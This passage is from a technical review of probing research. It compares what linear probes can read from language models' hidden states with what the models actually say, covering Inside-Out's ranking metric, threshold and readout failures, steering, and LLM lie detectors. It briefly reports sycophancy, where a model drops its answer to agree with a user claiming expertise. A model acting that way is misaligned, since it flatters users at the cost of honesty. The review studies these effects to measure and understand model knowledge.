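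Ying and colleagues also found much better transfer. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others. They failed on sycophancy (AUC about 0.55), where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The labels may partly explain this failure, because they record whether the model abandoned its original answer, which could have been wrong. The model might also have good reason to defer to someone with a doctorate in the subject.

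Unlike in the test that left out the target task, this probe was trained on examples from every dataset, and it did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction that narrower training fails to find. But a single direction can also combine several separate signals. If factual truth moves the hidden state along one axis and sycophancy moves it along another, a probe that adds the two coordinates could classify both, even if the model has nothing that represents truth in general. Ying and colleagues also found that pushing the hidden states along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along the narrower directions improved them, so the model may not use the general direction.

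The choice of training examples may matter more than the type of probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight existing linear probes for truth, lying or deception, which differed mainly in their training data. The probe trained on plain factual statements could perform poorly when the same model was in a chat. Poulis and colleagues found that telling the model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction and can improve a probe's transfer to other factual tasks. A probe may therefore fail on a new set of facts because the format changed, even if the model encodes those facts just as well.

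## Comparing what the hidden states reveal with what the model says

Lucky guesses by the probe can account for the whole gap between probe accuracy and generation accuracy. Suppose a model has learned 300 out of 1,000 facts and generates all 300 correctly but no others, so its generation accuracy is 30%. A probe judges whether one candidate answer to each question is right, and half of the candidates are. If the probe is perfect on the 300 learned facts and guesses on the other 700, it gets about 350 of those right by chance. Its accuracy is then about 65%, which is 35 points higher than the generation accuracy.

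A simple correction puts the two scores on the same scale:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With chance at 50%, the probe's 65% becomes 30%, and the gap disappears. But this correction works only if the probe guesses blindly whenever the fact is missing. Suppose that 140 of the 350 wrong candidates for unknown facts are obviously wrong, such as a footballer where the question asks for a band. A probe that rejects those 140 and accepts everything else is right on 350 + 140 = 490 of the 700 unknown facts. Its overall accuracy is 79%, or 58% after the correction, which would suggest 28 points of inaccessible knowledge even though the model has none.

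Published comparisons have both problems. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), small models almost never produced the right answer to some kinds of question, such as who wrote a book, but preferred the right name to a random one at least 50% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that the models' stored knowledge favours the right answer. Random guessing would also score 50%, so the low end of that range is not evidence of knowledge.

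*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for a specialised domain cut its score on TriviaQA from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. Guessing can't explain the difference, because a model that went from knowing 65% of the answers to 44% would still drop from about 74% to 58% on four-option questions. But the multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so they can't show that the model still recognises the TriviaQA answers it stopped producing.

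### Recognition without a probe

Models can be better at judging answers than at producing them, even without a probe. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings, and regularly asked them to give the answers and to judge candidate answers. Every model learned to judge answers before it learned to produce them. At some stages, judgment accuracy was well above chance while generation accuracy was near zero. When training moved on to unrelated facts, generation accuracy collapsed, while judgment accuracy declined more slowly.

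Davidson and colleagues correct for chance by subtracting the score a model could get by always giving whichever verdict is more often correct. If only one candidate in ten is wrong, for example, a model must be right more than 90% of the time to score above zero. This removes the credit for guessing, but judging and generating still have different maximum scores. When half the candidates are wrong, a perfect judge scores 0.5 and a perfect generator scores 1.

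When a fact's answer in the training text was replaced with a new one, the models began giving the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. Accepting the right answer is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless the model also rejects the alternatives.

A gap between a probe and open generation combines the difference between recognition and recall with the difference between hidden states and output. Researchers can isolate the second difference by giving the probe and the model the same task. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains probes to predict the right option and compares their predictions with the model's choices from the same options. The probes were consistently more accurate than the model, and their advantage appeared after the middle layers. *RankAlign* (2025) scores a range of candidate answers by generation and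 by yes-or-no judgment, then measures how closely the two sets of scores correlate.

### Ranking every candidate answer

The most developed comparison is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they collect many candidate answers and form every possible pair of a right answer and a wrong one. A scoring function then gives each candidate a number, and the score K is the share of pairs it ranks correctly:

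K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

A tie counts as a failure. K is similar to AUC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so distinguishing easy questions from hard ones doesn't raise K. With random scores, K averages 0.5 for any function, so the chance levels match.

A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the function scores the right answer above the wrong one in every pair, and 0 otherwise. Gekhman and colleagues call K* = 1 perfect knowledge.

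They divide scoring functions into external ones, which use only the model's output probabilities, and internal ones, which can also use its hidden states. They tested three external functions:

- The answer probability is the chance that the model writes exactly this answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
- The length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of those token probabilities, so that long answers don't score low just for being long.
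- The True judgment comes from a separate prompt that shows the model the question and the candidate and asks whether the candidate is correct. The score is the probability of the "correct" option.

The internal function is a linear probe on the model's hidden state after the model has read the question and the candidate. They define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal function has a higher average K than every external function, by more than a small margin that they set using a test of statistical significance.

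They applied this to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all instruction-tuned, with about 1,700 test questions per model. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because the answers are hard to guess and usually unique. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers at temperature 1 to each question, and another language model labelled them right or wrong. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the dataset's answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

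They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each question's greedy answer with a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature, to keep the probe from learning only whether the model knows the answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true.

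### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma's scores for the six candidates:

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | True judgment | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
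| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so K is 3/8. True judgment ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and ranks "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so K is 8/8 and K* is 1.

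The probe's output is also meant to be the probability that a candidate is correct. It gave "Volvo Buses" less than 50% and "Volvo" only 8%, so a true-or-false classifier using these scores and the usual 50% threshold would have rejected every candidate. Perfect knowledge here means only that the probe ranked both correct answers above the wrong ones. With six candidates, a random order would do that one time in 15, so the result for a single question means little.

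### How large the gap is

The probe had a higher average K than every external function for all three models and all four kinds of question, and each difference was statistically significant. The average gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so an increase in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a gap of 40%.

The True judgment was the best external function every time, so these gaps compare the probe with the model's judgment of the same candidates, not recognition with recall. Llama's gap is small because its True judgments were much better than its answer probabilities. Much of what Llama failed to produce was therefore still available from its output when it judged candidate answers.

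Gekhman and colleagues left out the roughly 8% of questions on which every sampled answer was right. They mention the alternative of including these questions with a K of 1 for every function, which would make the relative gap somewhat smaller.

The probe sometimes identified a right answer that the model never produced. In 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate even though that answer appeared in none of the samples. In a separate count, an average of 7.2% of questions met three conditions: no sample gave a right answer in any wording, the dataset's answer had a probability below 1%, and K* was 1.

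Luck is unlikely to explain these figures. Judging by the paper's counts, each question about a spouse seems to have had more than 200 different candidate answers, so ranking them at random would put a single correct answer first less than 0.5% of the time. But a model that never gives the correct answer in 1,000 samples may still be able to produce it, because an answer with a 0.1% probability per sample has a 37% chance of never appearing.

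### Choosing among the samples

If the probe can rank answers well, it should be able to improve accuracy by choosing among the samples. Orgad and colleagues had tried this with 30 samples per question, and Gekhman and colleagues repeated it with 1,000:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
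| Sample with the highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe's choice | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice, with the right answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

The probe's choice beat greedy decoding by 2.5 points (12% in relative terms) and the highest-probability sample by 1.4 points. The table has no row for choosing by the model's own True judgments, so it doesn't show whether the probe did better than those would have.

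Adding the right answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%, a 53% relative improvement over greedy decoding. This shows that the probe failed on many questions because the samples didn't include a right answer. The method isn't usable, because it requires knowing the answer.

Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one point when the probe chose its answers, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3 points. A relative gap can be large simply because the external score is low, so it does not reliably predict how many more questions a model could get right.

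### What else could produce the gap

The probe learned from 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the True judgment came from a prompt with no examples. The training questions covered different facts, so the probe couldn't have memorised the test answers, but it could have learned what right answers tend to look like. All its right examples matched the dataset's own name for the answer, while its wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd text. The answers added to the test also came from the dataset, so if the probe partly detects the style of those names, it will rank the added answers too highly.

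One check would be to add a wrong name from the same dataset, such as the manufacturer from another question, and see how often the probe ranks it first. Another would be to train a probe on a different model's hidden states for the same questions and answers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes this kind of comparison using only the questions, to separate what any model could detect in a question from what is specific to the model answering it.

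Another weakness is that Gekhman and colleagues tested only a few external functions, while the definition requires the probe to beat every possible one. Besides the three above, they tried asking the models to rate their confidence in words or numbers, which worked badly. A better prompt for the True judgment, or a few examples in it, might close much of Gemma's gap. But they also tested only one kind of internal function, and a better one might widen the gap.

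K depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly placed threshold can't explain these results. Such a threshold does explain the gap that *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found between a probe and a model's yes-or-no answers.

The way the candidates were collected also puts the answer probability at a disadvantage. The wrong candidates are answers the model tends to give, while the added right answer is one it didn't give in 1,000 tries, so the answer probability will almost never rank that answer first. This matters less for the 40% gap, where the baseline is the True judgment.

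Each question had only one wording, although the definition of K averages over all wordings. Gemma might name Volvo Buses if asked instead who built the B58 bus. The models also had to answer immediately, without thinking, and the researchers say that a carefully written prompt might have produced much better results. The test therefore showed that "Volvo Buses" was inaccessible under one question and one prompt, but not that Gemma can't say it.

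### Recognising an answer and finding it

*On the Tip of the Tongue* uses cues, as Tulving and Pearlstone did with people, rather than testing recognition by having a model rank answers supplied to it. It gives the model the first token of the right answer and lets it write the rest. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors made by 16 models.

The first token can also help the model guess. For example, a model told that the 1900 Olympic host city begins with "P" could guess Paris. To control for this, the paper paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. It used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely ones, and compared first tokens that the model had given about the same probability. If the first token only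 helped the model guess, the model should continue from a correct token and an incorrect one with equal confidence.

In four models, the right start led to a more confident continuation on 60% to 67% of questions, where chance is 50%. This is evidence that the models have some information about the right answer beyond what the token reveals. The preference is much weaker than the perfect rankings in *Inside-Out* might suggest, but the two studies used different questions and the cue contains only the start of the answer.

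Llama 3.1 8B could rarely find the right start by itself. In one test, it generated an answer from each of 36 possible first characters and chose the answer it scored highest. At least one of these answers was right for two-thirds of questions, but the method improved accuracy no more than beam search, a standard way of searching for high-probability text. The model's confidence was higher after the right start than after most of the others, but usually lower than after the start it had originally chosen.

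### Kinds of disagreement

A higher average score doesn't mean that the probe is right whenever it disagrees with the model. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the two question by question using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true or false statements (CREAK). The model's answer was the option to which it gave the higher probability, and a linear probe on the last layer judged the same options. They sorted the disagreements into three main types:

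- Confabulation means that the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception" means that the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues took the term from earlier work and do not claim that the models intend to deceive.
- Heterogeneity means that the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.

| Questions | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
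|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was uncertain. The probe's confidence also matched its accuracy better than the models' confidence did. When the probe gave an answer a 70% probability, that answer was right about 70% of the time, whereas the models were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK.

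Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", along with many probe errors. But the models' own answers on CREAK were barely better than chance, which may mean that the prompt failed to make them judge the statements at all. Liu and colleagues think better prompts probably exist.

A weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six cases, so the model's output must contain some useful information that the probe missed.

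Liu and colleagues also tested how much the labelled examples matter by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on questions with their correct answers. The fine-tuned model's answers were more accurate than the original probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these results don't show that the original model could have given those answers with a better prompt.

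### What a request requires

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, found a larger gap for a different kind of information, namely what a model would need in order to carry out a user's request. They labelled each request on three questions:

- Does it need information from an outside source?
- Does it need calculation or other processing?
- Does it change something in the outside world?

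"What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no processing, and changes nothing. The three labels have eight possible combinations, so both the probe and the model would get all three right 12.5% of the time by guessing.

They trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt before the model had written anything, and tested them on 920 others. They also gave each model the written definitions and four labelled examples, and asked it to state the labels. As a baseline, they trained classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 requests, without using the hidden states of the models under test. These are the shares of requests with all three labels correct:

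| Model | Probe | Best text-only classifier | Model's stated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 86.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 86.0% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 54.4% |

The gaps between probe and statement range from 25 to 38 points. For Llama, only the probe was fully right on 29.6% of requests and only the statement on 3.6%, so the disagreements were far more one-sided than on BoolQ or SciQ.

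Most of the gap may come from the labelled training. The text-only classifier has no access to the models' internal representations, yet it beat the models' statements by 17 to 32 points. The probes beat the classifier by only 7 to 9 points. Some of the labels also depend on conventions that are easier to learn from 1,600 examples than from four. For instance, "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user plans to book one.

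Llama's results on the separate questions fit this explanation. The probe and Llama's statements were almost equally accurate on whether a request changes something (99.2% and 98.0%), but the probe was much more accurate on whether a request needs outside information (97.3% and 78.8%). The second question leaves more room for interpretation because its definition treats anything the model can answer from memory as available.

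Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that answering requires checking live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. The probes got all three labels right on 58% to 62% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only classifiers. The hidden states therefore contain information about the requirements beyond the word patterns that those classifiers use. A gap between the probes and the models' stated labels would be harder to attribute to such patterns on these requests, but the paper doesn't report scores for the stated labels on them. Choo and colleagues also caution that they measured the gap with one prompt, and that the models might state the labels correctly with other prompts or further training.

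## How an answer is lost between the final hidden state and the output

After a model computes its last hidden state, it multiplies the state by the output table to get the logits, and a decoding method then uses them to choose a token. If a probe finds the answer in the last hidden state but the model writes something else, the answer was lost in one of these two steps.

For a yes-or-no question, the two steps together work like a linear probe. Each token has its own row of weights u in the output table, and its logit is u · h, where h is the last hidden state after rescaling. A model restricted to two answers and using greedy decoding says YES whenever this margin is positive:

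margin = logit of YES − logit of NO = (u_YES − u_NO) · h

A researcher's probe computes the same kind of sum, but the researcher fits its coefficients and threshold to labelled examples of the task. The model must use the same two rows for every text in which "yes" or "no" might come next, and its threshold is always zero. The model can therefore fail where a probe succeeds, either because its coefficients define a poor direction for the task or because zero is the wrong threshold.

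### What survives each step

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, describe the chain using conditional entropy. Let Z be the right answer, R the last hidden state, S the logits of the candidate answers, and Ẑ the candidate with the highest logit. Then

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Here H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about the right answer that remains after making perfect use of R. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, so neither step can reduce this uncertainty. The difference H(Z | S) − H(Z | R) is the information about the right answer that R contains but the candidate logits S lack. Comparing a probe of R with the model's answer can't measure this difference, because that comparison covers both steps.

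Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, 0 and 1. The hidden state is the right answer, R = Z, and the logits are S = (0, Z − 2). The logits are therefore (0, −2) when the right answer is 0 and (0, −1) when it is 1. The first logit is always higher, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever the right answer is 1. A probe of the hidden state is right on all of those errors, but the second logit also determines the right answer. H(Z | R) and H(Z | S) are both zero, while H(Z | Ẑ) is one bit, where Ẑ is the model's answer, so the entire loss happens when the model picks the higher logit. A rule that answers 1 whenever the second logit is above −1.5 would correct every error without using the hidden state.

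If S contains the logits of the whole vocabulary, the first step usually loses nothing. A model with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state and 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary computes 100,000 logits, each a weighted sum of the same 4,096 rescaled numbers. Unless the output table has an unusual structure, one can recover the rescaled state from the logits, and any linear probe of that state has an exact equivalent that reads the logits instead. Information is then lost only if S contains just some of the logits, such as those of YES and NO.

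### Tokens that can never come first

However, some tokens can be impossible to choose when a model has many more tokens than dimensions. Suppose that one token's row in the output table is the average of three other rows. The token's logit is then the average of the other three logits for any hidden state. It can't be higher than the highest of them, so greedy decoding will never choose that token. The same applies to any token whose row is a weighted average of other rows, at least in models that don't add a fixed bias to each logit.

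Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 models for tokens that can never get the highest score, taking bias terms into account. They found some in 13 models, all translation models from a single collection. The seven language models they checked, including GPT-2 and BERT, had none. Of the 427 different tokens affected, only two were word stems, and most were single characters or noise.

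The output table is therefore unlikely to be why a model fails to say "Oasis". However, a token passes the search if any hidden state within broad limits would rank it first, and the model might never produce such a state. Sampling can still choose a token that greedy decoding can't, because the token's probability is never exactly zero.

### Decoding the state and the logits

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether answers are lost between the final hidden state and the logits, using facts supplied in the prompt. The task comes from an earlier study, *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026). Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words (for example, "lock: balance"), adds 64 random tokens as a distraction, and asks for the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the model can't answer from stored knowledge.

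In the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, a linear probe predicted the right action on an average of 32% of the errors, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight actions. In most models, the probe was still wrong on most errors. To check that it wasn't just detecting which words were in the prompt, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and changed only the noun in the question. The probe predicted the new noun's action about half the time, also compared with 12.5% by chance.

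The later study trained two decoders on Pythia-1.4B, using prompts with six pairs. One read the last hidden state, and the other read the logits of the 25 possible action words. The study then tested both on prompts with a different wording, on which the model made 193 errors at the final training checkpoint. On these errors, the logit decoder's average penalty was 0.007 lower than the hidden-state decoder's (95% interval: 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher), so the comparison detected no advantage for the hidden state.

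That is weak evidence that the logits keep everything, because neither decoder worked well. The state decoder was right on 14.0% of the errors and the logit decoder on 18.1%, while a random choice among the six actions in the prompt would be right on 16.7%. The model's second choice was right on 43 of the 193 errors, or 22%. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that they had only 20 training examples for each possible answer and tested one model seed and one new wording.

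Probes did far better in a separate set of 400 prompts at the same checkpoint, where the researchers could select the layer. They identified the right action in 225 of the model's 272 errors. In 147 of those cases, the model had given the right action a probability below one in six. The logits can still contain the information when the probability is low. In the counterexample, the model never gives the answer 1 a probability above 27%, yet that answer can be identified perfectly from the logits.

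The same paper tested whether steering could correct the errors. At a selected layer, it pushed the hidden state away from the action the model had chosen and towards the one the probe had chosen, then ran the remaining layers. These are the numbers of errors repaired in Pythia-1.4B at three points in its training:

| Training step | Errors | Towards the probe's answer | Towards the right answer | Random direction |
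|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 56 | 239 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 174 | 241 | 21 |

When the probe is right, pushing towards its answer is the same as pushing towards the right answer. The extra repairs in the fourth column must therefore come from errors on which the probe was wrong. There were at least 183 such errors at step 8,000 and at least 67 at step 143,000. Steering with the probe helped so little at step 8,000 because of the probe's mistakes, even though the later layers already responded to a push in the right direction.

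Steering can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Across all 400 test prompts, it lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000 but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training.

The repairs show that later layers can turn this change into the right word. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that this doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction. The repairs also don't show that the original fault was in the readout, because they were applied at an earlier layer. The selected layer differed between checkpoints, and the public release lacks some of the data and code behind the results.

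In another test, six models had to track the value of a variable through a Python program. Probes often recovered the right value when the model gave a wrong one, but they did no better than the model's own logits for any of the six.

### A model that always says yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* provides a much clearer case of loss at the last step. In its test, models judge whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. The test uses 30 logical structures, each written on 20 topics, for 600 arguments. Each argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differs by a single edit, usually an added or removed negation. Models are prompted to answer with one word, YES or NO.

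Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES to all 1,200 items. Its accuracy was therefore exactly 50%, and its answers contained no information about which conclusions were valid. It still answered YES every time when the two options appeared in the opposite order.

The paper measures the hidden information with AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which here reflects how well a score ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones. The ROC curve plots the share of valid conclusions accepted against the share of invalid ones accepted as the threshold falls. The area covers every possible threshold, so one badly placed threshold can't reduce it.

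A linear probe at layer 18 distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 when tested on logical structures it had not trained on. The margin between the YES and NO logits also distinguished them quite well, with an AUC of 0.887 without any training. But the margin averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and YES had the higher logit for every conclusion, valid or invalid.

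To repair this, the researchers compared the margin with a fitted threshold instead of zero. They fitted the threshold on 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The fitted value was about 2.93. If a valid conclusion had a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one 2.5, for example, the original model would accept both, while the new rule would accept only the valid one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%.

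The threshold can be set without labelled examples. Setting it at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, also gave 81.0% accuracy. A method that estimates the model's bias from meaningless placeholder text gave only 55.9%. The right threshold depends on the prompt. A threshold fitted to one wording gave 77% to 83% accuracy on wordings with similar offsets, but only 63% to 75% on wordings whose offsets differed by about two standard deviations.

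Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUC barely changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). Letting the model think at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margin achieved that accuracy, so thinking must do more than shift the margin.

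The model's tendency to answer yes probably doesn't come from training that rewards agreeable answers. The version of Qwen3-0.6B from before that training also accepted nearly everything, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

### Three diagnoses

Comparing the probe with the margin suggests what has gone wrong when a model's answers are no better than chance:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the probe | AUC of the margin | Repair that the paper expects to work |
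|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A fitted threshold |
| Misaligned readout | High | Near 0.5 | Access to the hidden states |
| Nothing detectable | Low | Low | None |

Qwen3-0.6B's main problem on the logic task was the wrong threshold. The direction of the readout was a smaller problem, since the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, a difference well outside the margin of error.

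The last entry in the table is too pessimistic, because a linear probe's failure at one moment doesn't mean that the model can't work out the answer later. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 47.8% on four-option versions of the GSM8k arithmetic problems, and a probe of its hidden states scored only 50.3%. When the model answered the problems in free text, it scored 91.6%, presumably because it could write out the calculation.

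Varying the prompt further supported the threshold explanation. The logic study tested 120 combinations of five models, three wordings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations where the labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction (rank correlation −0.93). Across prompts, each model's AUC varied much less than its accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, fitting a threshold to each prompt reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2.

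The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. The larger models often had these labels backwards. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that the margin in favour of "follows" was almost always larger for the invalid conclusion than for the valid one. No threshold can fix a reversed ranking, and the fitted one left accuracy at about 50%. Swapping the two labels would correct nearly all the answers, but noticing the reversal requires enough labelled examples.

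### How much of the signal was logic

A probe can do well on this task without using the premises. Many false conclusions were made by adding or removing a "not", which can make a sentence less plausible by itself. A probe trained on the conclusions alone still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. For false conclusions that swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is better evidence that the model had checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

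The maze control removes this shortcut. An ant starts at a known point and makes a series of moves, and the model is asked whether it ends at a given position. Every false position is the true end of another ant's path, so the position alone doesn't indicate the answer, and a probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every question.

| Length of path | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
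|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On long paths, the probe found almost nothing, which is reassuring because it shows that the method does not find hidden knowledge everywhere. On short paths, the probe found some information, but the margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage over chance. The paper's claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output logits holds for the logic task but not for this one.

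### Larger models

These are the logic results for three sizes of Qwen3:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choosing the higher of the YES and NO logits | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

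The larger models had no serious problem with the threshold for choosing between YES and NO, so fitting one made almost no difference. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free-form answers because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses. It was right in 93.7% of the rest. An evaluation that scored those 113 responses as wrong would understate how well the model could judge the conclusions.

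The probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B, barely distinguishable from zero. The probe was still right on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 items the 4B model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was 95.0% against the model's 93.2%, a net gain of about 22 items, so it must have been wrong on about 30 items the model got right.

### When the model writes the conclusion

The researchers chose a yes-or-no task after having problems with open generation. They had asked models to write the conclusions themselves, then trained probes to predict from the hidden states which conclusions were correct. As a baseline, they gave a classifier ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

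When keywords determined which answers counted as correct, the baseline had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two stronger language models judged the answers instead, the baseline for the 4B model scored 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probe scored 0.818 and 0.837. Most wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, so anyone could spot them without looking inside the model.

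The labels were also unreliable. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of answers as correct, but the strict judges accepted only 5.5%. Whether an answer contains the expected keywords depends partly on features like its length, which the hidden states also encode. A probe can therefore learn to predict the labelling errors, even on new arguments. Even before the model wrote anything, a classifier using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises, did better than every probe.

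These results are a good reason to include such baselines, but they may not carry over to short factual answers. For example, Orgad and colleagues ask a question about a World Heritage Site. "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon" are both single Welsh place names, so length and format would not reveal which is the right answer.

### Why a threshold can't explain every gap

The logic study tests models of up to 8 billion parameters on invented arguments in English. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so the study doesn't test whether a wrong threshold also hides facts stored in the weights. A constant offset can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores.

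Gekhman and colleagues calculated the model's True judgment from only two logits, those for "correct" and "incorrect". The judgment is the difference between the two logits, called the margin, converted into a probability. Subtracting the same constant from every margin changes the judgments but not their order.

Take Gemma's judgments of who made the Volvo B58, and subtract 3 from each margin:

| Candidate | True judgment | Margin | Margin minus 3 | New judgment |
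|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | 0.980 | 3.89 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.980 | 3.89 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.941 | 2.77 | −0.23 | 0.44 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.926 | 2.53 | −0.47 | 0.38 |

With a threshold of 0.5, all four candidates pass under the original judgments, while "BMW" and "Volvo" fail under the new ones. But "Volvo" still scores below both BMW answers, and "Volvo Buses" still ties with "BMW Group", so K remains 5/8. An offset that varies between questions would also leave K unchanged, although it would lower an AUC calculated over all the questions together.

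An offset that depends on the candidate would not cancel out. For example, Gemma might be more likely to label any answer containing "BMW" correct because it is a famous company. One could estimate this offset as the candidate's average margin across many unrelated questions, then subtract it. The external scores in *Inside-Out* did not include this correction, which could close some of the gap without access to the hidden states. A strong tendency to answer "correct" might also lower K if it pushed the probabilities so close to 1 that rounding made them equal, because K counts ties as failures.

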